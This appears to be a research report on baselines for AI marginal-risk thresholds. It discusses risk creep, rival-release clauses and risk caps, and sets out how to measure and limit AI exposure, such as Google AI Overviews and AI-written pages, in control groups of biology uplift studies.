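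The best closed models are a poor guide to what people can already do, though. A closed model that reliably refuses dangerous requests gives an attacker little, so an open model of equal ability could add a great deal. The baseline should be the help people can actually get with other companies' safeguards in place. Ranking by distance from the frontier also lets a developer avoid scrutiny by waiting. A model that would need the most intensive testing this year may qualify for the lightest treatment once other companies have moved ahead, even though it is no safer.

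Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors, but they consider marginal risk sensible in general and easier to measure than total risk. They find a partial precedent in virus research, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

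European transport regulation has a similar-sounding rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Under this rule, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Small increases therefore cannot accumulate, whereas a threshold of 1.5 over today's tools allows an increase of almost 50% at every release. Risk creep thus requires both a moving baseline and a tolerance for small increases. A company could reduce it by setting the tolerance much lower, but it would then need very large studies to check whether it had complied.

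### Why the order of releases matters

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each of which would raise people's scores from 30 points to 60. If the first company releases its model without safeguards, it adds 30 points. If the second releases its model a week later, it adds none, because people can already score 60 with the first. Comparing each model with the tools available at its release therefore makes only the first look dangerous, even though both are equally so. This gives a company that wants to stay below such a threshold a reason to let a less careful rival release first.

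A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows how large the effect can be. The post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter countered with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The first developer adds 80 percentage points of risk. The second adds 16, because it matters only in the 20% of cases where the first has caused no disaster, and the third adds 3.2. The total is 99.2%, which is 31 times the third developer's contribution, even though all three behave identically.

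The commenter's arithmetic is right, and it counts against using marginal risk as a general rule. The third developer could correctly call its own contribution small when disaster is almost certain. The post also calls the practice "anti-cooperative", since developers ought to coordinate so that nobody builds a system with unacceptable risks. It criticizes accepting marginal risk as a policy, not individuals who reason this way about their own choices.

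Including rivals' expected releases in the baseline makes the problem worse. If each company in the first example expects the other to release its model, each can calculate that its own release adds nothing. Both then release, and people go from 30 points to 60 although neither company's assessment recorded any uplift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Counting only tools that are already available removes the circular reasoning, but the company that releases second still has an advantage.

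### When one company is careless

If the baseline is today's tools, the least responsible developer can set the standard for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that irresponsible companies might shift the baseline by releasing risky models. Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which one defection leads several competitors to lower their safeguards to avoid falling behind.

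The usual defence is that once a dangerous model is out, protecting a similar one achieves little. In the earlier example, dropping the safeguards would add only 5 points, because an unprotected rival already brings people to 55. Williams and colleagues point out that this defence assumes attackers know about the rival's model and can switch to it easily. Some may know only the more famous product or find an open model too hard to set up. The defence also assumes that two models are no more useful together than the better one alone, which the brief describes as unlikely. To measure any joint benefit, researchers would have to give the treatment group the new model as well as all of today's tools, including the rival.

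The defence of comparing a model with today's tools is weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. If one model sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second model with the same fault harms additional people because more people are exposed to that advice. The comparison can still be useful for accidents, but it has to include the number of users as well as the models' capabilities.

Companies may also misjudge their rivals. A developer that wants to rely on a rival's release needs to know that the rival's model has crossed a threshold and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep some safeguards confidential and may exaggerate what their models can do. Even a company's own models are hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively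 crossed the threshold that required them.

thezvi is more sympathetic to rival-release clauses like OpenAI's, and thinks they create good incentives if everyone can agree on what counts as dangerous. The first company to act recklessly loses much of the benefit, because its competitors may follow. But two companies could each claim that the other was the reckless one. To prevent this, thezvi proposes that the company relaxing its safeguards should name the other and explain what it did wrong. A trusted third party would also confirm that the company's model is no more capable and that its protections include everything the rival has and more. These conditions would make the clause much harder to use as an excuse, although they depend on an outsider having access to both companies' models.

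Open-weight releases need an even stricter comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful for a single release, but warns that relying on this alone could lead to exponential growth in risk. It adds that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, while nobody can effectively withdraw published weights. Suppose the rival at 55 points is a closed model, and its owner repairs its safeguards a month later, so that today's tools bring people only to 45. An open model that brings people to 60 seemed to add 5 points at release, but it now adds 15 and will remain available. When deciding whether to publish weights, a careful assessor would therefore exclude from the baseline any help that another company could soon withdraw.

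### Today's tools without generative AI

A current AI-free baseline avoids some faults of both approaches because it includes non-AI progress but does not rise when developers release stronger models. Suppose that better videos and cheaper supplies alone multiplied the success rate by 1.1 while the five models in the risk-creep example came out. If the effects multiply, people with the fifth model succeed 2.74 times as often as people did at the fixed date, 2.49 times as often as people today without AI, and 1.2 times as often as people using today's tools. The 2.49 figure measures the contribution of AI as a whole, which a legislator needs to know when deciding whether to concentrate on AI models or on laboratory suppliers.

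*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without large language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment, and then estimates how much the models add. Because historical records mostly describe past conditions, the resulting baseline is closer to a fixed-date one than to a current one unless modellers adjust for later changes in prices, methods and defences.

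Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI-accelerated research also uses an AI-free comparison. One way to meet it is for the actual or expected rate of progress in AI capabilities to be double two other rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without them. Anthropic has records of the observed rate, but once AI does much of the work, nobody can observe how fast research would go without it. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could claim that progress would have been fast without AI.

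In biology, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as AI. A human-written laboratory protocol may include an improvement suggested by a model, and an ordinary website may run on code written by one. Excluding everything AI has influenced would remove a growing part of the internet, so the baseline would no longer match the resources people actually use. Under a loose definition, the baseline would again include AI, and a developer that wanted its model to appear harmless could count AI-made resources as ordinary ones. Researchers should therefore publish their definition before they see any results.

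The AI-free baseline also doesn't help with a decision about a single release. It attributes the combined effect of all five models to the fifth, as the fixed date does, and it has to be remeasured whenever non-AI tools improve.

### Using one baseline to trigger safeguards and another to judge a release

A developer can compare its models with the tools available on a fixed date to decide when safeguards become compulsory. In the risk-creep example, the third model and all later ones would need them. The developer can also compare a particular model with today's tools to help decide whether to publish its weights or delay its release for more testing.

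A second trigger measured against today's tools adds little if it is set at the same level as the fixed-date trigger. In ratios, T/C0 = (T/Ct) × (Ct/C0). A model that multiplies success by 1.5 over today's tools also multiplies it by at least 1.5 over the fixed-date baseline, unless people can do less now than they could then, for instance because suppliers screen orders more strictly.

The combination fails if the second comparison can cancel the first. Suppose the third model's developer ignores the rule and releases it unprotected. The fourth developer finds that its model adds only a factor of 1.2 and drops its own safeguards, and the fifth does the same. The success rate then reaches 24.9%, the same as with no fixed date. To prevent this, a developer could use the comparison with today's tools to tighten its requirements but never to loosen them. That rule would sometimes force companies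 to maintain protections that achieve little, which is the burden Anthropic objects to. A reasonable compromise would be to allow exceptions only after an independent check, as thezvi suggests.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's own compromise, developers promise standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to do the same. Sharing would reduce the errors that Williams and colleagues worry about. But the promise gives little protection against a general decline, because a company can keep it while everyone's standards fall together.

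The default level of protection also matters, because it applies when nobody can tell what rivals are doing. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic will go beyond it if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Without information about rivals, the new policy therefore leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did.

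### Reporting both results

If developers publish both comparisons, readers can subtract one uplift from the other to see how far the baseline has drifted. This suits regulators, outside researchers and others who need to track total risk over time but don't have to approve each release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

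Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, assess both the overall risk and the company's marginal contribution. Williams and Freund prefer this to the old policy's escape clause, which they think would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic still has that incentive, because a small contribution helps to justify a release, but readers can now compare the claim with the company's estimate of the overall risk.

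A developer could still manipulate such a report by headlining the smaller number, or by using an easy task for one comparison and a hard one for the other. The two figures should therefore come from the same tasks, graders and kind of participant. Williams and Freund also point out that the reports rely largely on self-reporting, and that independent review is required only in narrow circumstances. They expect that a report calling the risk unacceptably high while justifying deployment would provoke less reaction than a pause would have.

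### A cap on total risk

A cap specifies how much risk society will accept, so it addresses accumulation directly. Other industries have such limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, US aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

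*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. It cites a survey of other industries in which the maximum tolerated risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year. It also cites research that puts the risk of a biological catastrophe without AI at around 1% per year. On those figures, a cap on risk from all sources would be meaningless, because the risk without AI is already about 100 times the loosest limit.

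Their cap therefore applies only to the risk that AI adds. One example is a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. They prefer this to a ratio because the non-AI risk may fluctuate and a company could choose whichever estimate of it suited the company. They criticise Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tentatively set the misuse threshold for its highest safety level at the point where the risk from AI misuse equalled the risk without AI. If the risk without AI is 1% per year, AI could have added a hundred times the loosest tolerance in the survey before a model reached that level.

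The cap still needs an AI-free baseline, so the problem of defining one remains. The cap also has to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each received an allowance of 0.01 percentage points, together they could add about 0.1 percentage points, and the total would grow with every new company. Someone therefore has to divide a single allowance among them. Allocating it first come, first served would reward speed, while equal shares would give companies a reason to set up subsidiaries. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds. Anthropic likewise thinks outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would be the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations.

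Even a regulator with that authority could not calculate the yearly risk from an uplift study alone. It would also need to estimate how many people try to cause such harm, how often the authorities stop them and how much damage a successful attempt would do. These numbers are very uncertain, and a developer could stay under the cap by choosing low ones. The cap works best for decisions about the industry as a whole, where a government can weigh several independent estimates. For individual models, a capability threshold with a safety margin is easier to enforce. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests, for example, that a threshold for open-weights models could be set halfway to the level of a human expert.

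## Measuring how much AI an internet-only participant meets

Anyone who runs an internet-only control group needs to know how much AI its members encounter, whichever baseline a threshold uses. They can encounter it in summaries on search results pages, in web pages written with AI, and in features of browsers, code editors, office programs and scientific software.

Exposure to AI, use of it and help from it are different quantities. Participants are exposed if AI text appears on their screens. They use it if they read it and act on it. It helps them if they do better on the task than they would have without it. Published figures mostly measure exposure, and a few measure something close to use. They provide very little evidence of whether AI helps.

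### How often AI summaries appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from 8% to 95% of searches, mainly because researchers tested different kinds of query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, a paper by Grossman, Liu and colleagues for the SIGIR 2026 conference on information retrieval, compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Google's Gemini chatbot on 11,500 queries. The researchers collected the answers on 7 and 8 December 2025 through a service that simulated a phone in Newark, New Jersey. An Overview appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries they consider most representative of real users, 17.4% of product searches, and 94.6% of complex questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

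Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded people's everyday searches. Among US users of Chrome on desktop computers, about 42% of searches between 7 January and 10 February 2026 triggered an AI Overview.

Trending queries trigger far fewer Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US server between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7% returned an Overview. More than half of the queries were about sports. Grossman and colleagues got an Overview for only 8.1% of the trending queries they tried in December, so the 13.7% reflects the kind of query rather than a decline in Overviews by spring.

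| Queries | When | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending topics (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Trending topics (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Trending science topics (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 39.9% |
| People's own searches (Agarwal and Sen) | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Sample of real queries (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
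| Trending queries phrased as questions (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Complex explanatory questions (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 94.6% |

A query's wording, as well as its topic, affects whether it triggers an Overview. In the trending sample, 64.7% of questions triggered one, compared with 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84.3% for queries that began with "how". The gap between questions and other queries exaggerates the effect of phrasing, because people ask questions about different things from those they look up with keywords. When Grossman and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions as keywords on the same topics, the rate fell from 86.2% to 76.5%.

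A novice working through an unfamiliar technical task probably types many long explanatory questions, so they may see AI summaries on well over 42% of searches, while an expert who types the name of a reagent or a journal article may see them less often. Two control groups with the same rules could therefore encounter quite different amounts of AI.

### Technical biology and dangerous topics

Nobody seems to have published a rate for technical biology questions. The nearest figures are 39.9% for trending science topics, from a period that included the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission, and 94.6% for explanatory questions. The explanatory questions included one about what determines whether a phosphorylated protein is on or off, but Grossman and colleagues did not report biology separately.

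Nobody appears to have measured how often Google withholds summaries for dangerous biology, either. According to Xu and colleagues, Google says it suppresses Overviews for "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics" but doesn't publish the criteria. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) does report that neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode references content marked as not safe for work.

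A researcher shouldn't infer a rate from the policy, because rates can differ widely even between topics that are both sensitive in some sense. Only 7.5% of trending political queries returned an Overview, but 93.8% of questions did when Grossman and colleagues asked what individual US politicians were known for.

Even a strict filter would probably miss many of a participant's searches. Many questions in a dangerous project are about standard methods, equipment or terminology, and look harmless on their own. In studies that use a harmless stand-in task, as some laboratory trials do for safety, searches may not set off the filter at all. The control groups in these studies could then get more help from summaries than a real attacker would.

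### How reliable the summaries are

A summary can mislead a participant as well as help. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had an AI model check each claim against the pages its Overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

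This comes to about 1.4 unsupported claims per Overview, although 42% of Overviews had none. The rate was lower for science (8.2%) and health (5.2%). The overall rate may be too high because the researchers did not collect the text of social media posts and videos, which many Overviews cite. If all the claims in those Overviews were supported, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%.

A claim that no cited page supports may still be true, and a supported claim can be false if the page is wrong. The 11% therefore isn't the chance that a participant who trusts an Overview will make a mistake. That chance also depends on whether the participant checks the sources and whether the error concerns a step that matters.

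Two participants who type the same words may also see different summaries. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time, on the same kind of device and in the same city. On average, 66% of the sources cited in either Overview appeared in both, compared with 78% for ordinary results. Small edits to a query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", changed the Overviews' sources further.

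A researcher also can't reconstruct what participants saw by entering the same queries in Gemini. Although Google builds Overviews with a Gemini model, Overviews and the chatbot shared only 11% of their sources on average, compared with 18% for Overviews and ordinary results. Xu and colleagues likewise found that about 30% of the sites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results, so an Overview can lead participants to material they wouldn't otherwise have found.

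### Web pages written with AI

Participants who skip every summary may still read AI text on the sites they open. In April 2025 the marketing-software company Ahrefs ran an AI detector on 900,000 new web pages, one from each site, and found some AI-written text on about 74% of them. Only 2.5% of all the pages appeared to be entirely AI-written, so most of the 74% mixed human and AI writing.

The marketing firm Graphite used a different detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. By late 2024, about half of new articles were mostly AI-written. But Graphite classified about 86% of articles that ranked in Google Search as human-written. The second figure is more relevant to a control group, because people mostly open pages that a search engine shows them, and many of those pages are years old.

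Both estimates depend on detectors, which make mistakes, and neither covers technical biology specifically. A participant who relies on textbooks, journal articles and protocols from before 2022 may meet very little AI text, while one who reads recent blog posts and company websites may meet a lot.

AI-written pages also reach people when another AI system cites them. Grossman and colleagues found that, for questions about politicians, the share of queries citing Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model, was 13 percentage points higher in Gemini than in ordinary Google Search. A control group that can't use chatbots would avoid that source of exposure, but the example shows that a linked website may not have a human author.

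A participant's exposure to AI-written pages is especially weak evidence that AI helped them. A page that rephrases an older article gives readers little they couldn't already get from that article. A page could help if it explains existing material more clearly, combines scattered facts or answers a question that no human had written about. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the page with the human-written material the participant would otherwise have read.

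### AI features in everyday tools

A ban on chatbot websites doesn't cover the AI that software companies have built into other products. Google began adding Gemini to Chrome for US desktop users in September 2025. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer Office subscriptions in January 2025, and GitHub has offered a free version of its coding assistant in the editor VS Code since December 2024. Google's Colab, a website where many scientists run code, can also write code on request. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, has shown one-sentence machine-written summaries of papers since 2020.

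The best usage figures come from programmers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools in their work or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. These figures are self-reported, and many of the developers chose a dedicated AI tool, so they don't show how often a biology student comes across an AI feature by accident while writing a plan in Word.

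There seems to be no published count for participants in internet-only studies, or for scientific software in general. An average across products might not be very useful anyway, because how much a feature helps depends heavily on the task. Code completion could write much of the code in a data-analysis exercise but be no help at a laboratory bench. A writing assistant might raise a plan's score by making it clearer, without improving the biology.

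Scientific software often uses older kinds of machine learning, for instance to recognise cells in an image. If a study's baseline excludes only generative AI, participants can keep using many of these programs, but the researchers should list them, because an update may add a chatbot without changing the program's name.

### Experiments that hid AI summaries

Agarwal and Sen's study provides the most detailed evidence of how AI summaries change behaviour. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, use Chrome as their only browser, and have been browsing regularly. A browser extension then tracked what they did for two weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three versions of Google. For 396 people it left Google unchanged. For 374 it removed every AI Overview and moved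 the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The total of 1,065 was below the roughly 1,500 planned in the trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*.

In the April 2026 draft, people who saw an Overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose Overview the extension had hidden. Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38% when they appeared, and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that did not trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The groups also made about the same number of searches. A June revision puts the fall in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

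The effect on clicks came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect, so any record of exposure should include each Overview's position.

At the end, people with and without Overviews gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% in both groups had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. People in AI Mode rated satisfaction and quality at about 2.9 and ease at 3.2. They clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 in the group with unchanged Google.

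Dropout limits what the AI Mode results can show. Of the 770 people in the other two groups, 713 (93%) stayed active for the full two weeks. The AI Mode group lost far more people, because some removed the extension and some installed another one to get ordinary results back. Agarwal and Sen plot this loss as a curve without giving a percentage, and treat the comparison as exploratory. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the average rating would presumably have been even lower if everyone had stayed.

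In August 2026, Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa published a paper whose title states a similar conclusion, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience: Experimental Evidence*. Lazuk discusses it in *Examining New Research* (2026). Dobler's *Studie* (2026) reports a field trial in which using only AI Mode for a week lowered the rate of clicks to websites by 18.8 percentage points.

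Observational data point the same way. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked a source inside the Overview. The difference could be entirely due to Google showing Overviews for questions that need fewer clicks, but the randomised experiment makes that less likely, because people clicked almost as often on searches with a hidden Overview as on searches that never triggered one.

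### Why clicks and satisfaction don't show help

A fall in clicks is fairly good evidence that people use the summaries instead of visiting websites. But a person may stop clicking because the summary gave a correct answer, gave a wrong answer that sounded convincing, or made the question seem not worth pursuing. None of these experiments scored participants on a hard technical task, so their results can't show which reason applies.

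Clicks per search can also fall while people take in more information. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared readers who searched for news with and without AI answers. Those with AI answers opened 18.9% fewer articles per search, but they searched 29.4% more often and consumed 5.9% more article content in total. Their total information consumption, including the AI answers, rose by 82.2%, though consuming more information does not necessarily lead to a better result. Agarwal and Sen found no similar rise in how often people searched on Google, so the pattern may depend on the setting.

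Satisfaction ratings measure how people feel about their searches, but a novice often can't tell whether a technical answer is right. Most people in the hidden-Overview group also didn't know anything was missing, so they had no reason to rate Google lower even if some tasks took them longer.

Everyday searching is also a poor model of a long technical project. Participants with unchanged Google made about 98 searches each over two weeks, for whatever they needed. In a project with many dependent steps, a person may get stuck on two or three questions and find the rest easy. An AI summary that resolves one of those hard questions could decide whether the project succeeds, yet barely change an average over 98 searches. The summaries may also help only with the easy questions, so people could be highly satisfied with them even if they did nothing for the project's success.

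People take in what a summary contains even without clicking. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock results pages about debated health issues. Those who saw a summary moved towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who saw none. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, which is a reason to expect novices to rely on summaries. But adopting an opinion is much easier than completing a technical procedure.

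To measure directly how much AI summaries help participants, researchers would have to run an uplift study of the summaries on a difficult task. Agarwal and Sen's extension shows that researchers can hide summaries from a control group. Until someone runs such a study on technical biology, researchers can measure how much AI content participants see but have to treat its effect on their performance as unknown.

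### Measuring exposure in one's own study

Because published rates vary so much with the query, a researcher should measure exposure using the searches that participants make for the study's own task. The following procedure does this for AI summaries.

1. Ask a few people like the intended control participants to attempt the task, and record every search. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension built to capture searches in laboratory studies. Queries that the researchers invent themselves are a poor substitute, because their wording will differ from a novice's.
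2. Draw a random sample from the full log. Keep repeated queries, spelling mistakes and odd phrasing, so that common searches count more and the wording stays realistic.
3. Run each query on the computers or phones that participants will use, with the same browser, settings and network. Wait for the page to finish loading before deciding that it has no summary.
4. For each query, record the date and time, the place, the device, the language and whether the browser was signed in to an account. Save an image of the whole page and the full text of any summary, and note its position.
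5. Repeat the sample at the start, middle and end of the study, and run part of it twice on the same day to see how much the results vary by chance.

The dates matter because Google changes when summaries appear, as *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes for the period after their launch. Place and login state may matter less. Grossman and colleagues found that the sources changed only slightly between Newark and Austin, Texas, and that a signed-in laptop gave results close to those of their automated tool. But they tested only US cities and looked at which sources appeared, so a laboratory in another country can't rely on this finding. In a study of dangerous tasks, the query list may be sensitive, so researchers should restrict access to it.

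Suppose a researcher runs 200 sampled queries and 90 return an AI summary. The estimated exposure is 90/200, or 45%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 38% to 52%. Halving the margin would take about 800 queries.

This calculation treats the 200 queries as independent, but searches by the same person tend to be similar. If 20 people contributed 10 queries each, and queries from the same person had a correlation of 0.1 in whether they triggered a summary, the margin would grow to between 9 and 10 points. For the same total number of queries, sampling a few from many people gives a smaller margin than sampling many from a few. The margin also covers only sampling error on the day of the test, not any change Google makes the following week.

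The share of participants who see an AI summary can be much higher than the 45% rate per search. If each search had an independent 45% chance of showing a summary, only about 1 participant in 400 would get through ten searches without seeing one. In a task that takes several hours, it is reasonable to assume that nearly everyone in an unrestricted control group is exposed, so the number of summaries per person is more informative than the share of people who saw any.

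The saved pages and screen recordings from the pilot can help the researcher estimate how often participants used the AI summaries. Suppose participants stopped to read 60 of the 90 summaries, and a specialist judged that 20 of those 60 contained something relevant to the task. Exposure would be 45% of searches, apparent use 30%, and use of relevant material 10%. The 10% still wouldn't measure how much the summaries helped, because participants might have found the same facts on the next page they opened.

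To measure exposure to AI-written pages, the researcher can save every page participants open and run a detector on those whose text dates from after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The detector's error rate matters when AI text is uncommon. If it flags 10 of 100 pages but also wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, about half of the flagged pages could be false alarms. For the software on the study's machines, someone should list each program's version number and AI features, and note which features are on by default. Logs or screen recordings can then show whether participants used them.

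## Setting up the control group

A researcher who needs a 2023 baseline has to recruit people who use today's internet. McCaslin and colleagues raise this problem in an appendix to STREAM, their August 2025 reporting standard, where they summarise interviews with people who have run uplift studies. To keep AI out of the comparison, some researchers define the control group's tools as "2023 level online resources", a phrase STREAM credits to Anthropic. But by 2025 AI had already changed parts of the internet, so STREAM suggests keeping control participants away from certain search engines or websites, or spending time on other workarounds.

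Workarounds for keeping AI out of the control group range from a one-line instruction to a private copy of old web pages. Stricter designs keep out more AI, but they also tend to remove ordinary help, and a control group with too little help makes the model under test look more useful than it is. This report doesn't recommend a particular workaround.

| Design | Closest baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|
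| Ordinary search, chatbots forbidden | Today's search engines | Almost nothing |
| AI features hidden, or a search engine without them | Today's tools without generative AI | Low |
| AI sites blocked on supervised devices | Today's tools without generative AI | Moderate to high |
| List of permitted sites | Depends on the list | Moderate, mostly experts' time |
| Dated copy of the web | Tools of a fixed date | Very high |

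### Ordinary search as it is

The easiest design forbids chatbots and leaves the search engine on its default settings, including AI summaries. It suits OpenAI's Tier 1, which compares a model with search engines, but few other thresholds. The summaries give the group too much AI for a 2021 or AI-free baseline, and a current baseline would also include chatbots.

The rule against chatbots has also become hard to follow, because AI Overviews now lead into conversations in AI Mode. Researchers who use this design have to tell participants whether AI Mode counts as a chatbot and, if it does, monitor whether they use it.

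Researchers who want a true current baseline should let control participants use any AI system except the one under test. The extra cost is mostly subscriptions and training. People vary a lot in how well they use AI, so a control group that has good rival models but little practice with them will make the new model look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same training. If only the treatment group is trained, it may also learn some of the biology from the training.

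### Search with the AI features hidden

Researchers who want today's internet without generative AI can start by removing the AI answers from the search results page. Since May 2024, Google has offered a "Web" filter that reduces the page to text links. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, lets users turn off its AI answers. A browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen built can remove Google's AI Overviews without the participant having to do anything.

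The filter is free, but a participant who types a new search into the browser's address bar may land on the normal page again. Setting the browser to open filtered results by default largely solves this. An extension is more reliable until Google rearranges its page, so someone has to maintain it and test it every few days.

These methods can make search worse in ways unrelated to AI. The Web filter also removes video results and the short website extracts that Google displayed long before it had AI Overviews. A smaller search engine may rank technical pages less well than Google does. If control participants find less for either reason, their scores fall and the measured uplift rises. The methods also don't remove AI-written pages or AI features in other software.

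The treatment group needs the same search settings as the control group. Suppose a study tests Claude and hides Google's AI Overviews only from the control group. The treatment group then gets help from both Claude and Gemini, which generates the Overviews, and the study attributes all of that help to Claude.

To estimate how much AI search helps on the task, a researcher can run one control group with ordinary search and another with the search engine's AI features hidden. This comparison requires a fairly large study. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study needs about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

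### Why hiding summaries does not restore the search of 2023

A participant who sees no AI summaries in 2026 still searches the web of 2026. It has three more years of papers, tutorials and videos than the web of 2023, and many more AI-written pages. Some pages from 2023 have disappeared or moved behind a login. Google has also kept changing how it ranks results, so the same query can lead to different pages even when the old ones still exist.

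The participants have changed as well. Someone who has used chatbots every day for years may have learned to break a problem into better questions, or may be out of practice at judging websites. Turning off an AI feature on the results page doesn't reverse either effect.

In the invented scores used earlier, people average 30 with the tools available on the fixed date, 35 with today's tools without generative AI, and 45 with today's web search. Hiding the summaries might lower a group's score from 45 to only 37, since some AI-written pages remain. If people average 60 with the model being tested, the measured uplift would then be 23 points, though the uplift over the fixed date is 30. But if poor AI-written pages crowd out good ones, or the filter hides useful videos, the group might score 27, and the measured uplift would be 33. Because the error can go in either direction, a researcher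 can't fix the result by adding a standard correction.

Google also lets users restrict results to pages from before a chosen date. This is an easy improvement that should exclude most AI-written pages. But Google sometimes misjudges a page's date, site owners edit old pages, and deleted pages stay missing. Google also still ranks the results with its current system.

### Blocked AI sites on supervised devices

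In a stricter version, researchers lend participants a computer, block AI services on it and on the network, and record what the participants do. The baseline is still today's internet without generative AI, but it no longer depends on participants remembering a rule. The researchers have to pay for devices, filtering software, a supervised room and someone who updates the list of blocked services.

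A list of blocked AI tools includes only those the team knows about. New chatbots appear all the time, and a forum or laboratory supplier can add an AI assistant to a site that participants are allowed to use. AI Overviews are hard to block by web address because they appear within Google's results page. The filter has to let the whole page through or block Google entirely, so the researchers also need software that removes the AI Overview from the page.

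The block is worth testing before the study starts. If a researcher runs 200 realistic queries on the study's devices and sees no AI summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/200). At that rate, a participant who makes 100 searches might see one or two summaries, which is probably tolerable. The test needs repeating whenever Google changes its results page.

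McCaslin and colleagues point out that control participants in an AI study, unlike those in most drug trials, can easily get the treatment elsewhere and use it "after hours", when no one is supervising them. A study of determined attackers needs motivated participants, and paying them for each milestone is a reasonable way to motivate them, but it also gives them a reason to cheat. Participants who know each other may also share what they have learned, so AI help can reach a control participant who never opened a chatbot. Separate rooms and sessions reduce this sharing. Short tasks that start and finish under supervision avoid most of the problem, but tasks that last weeks can't be supervised throughout.

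### A list of permitted sites

Researchers can instead list what participants may use, such as certain textbooks, journals, protocol collections and video channels, and block everything else. This keeps out new AI tools, including ones the team has never heard of. The baseline depends on the list. Books and papers from before 2023 give a baseline fairly close to one from a fixed date, while live versions of well-known websites give one closer to today's internet without AI.

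A good list of sites helps the control group, because a specialist who picks fifty sites has already worked out which sources are relevant and trustworthy. A novice on the open web has to do that alone. A short list can also hurt, because someone stuck on an unusual problem might have found the answer in an obscure forum thread. Researchers can't tell from the control group's score which effect was larger.

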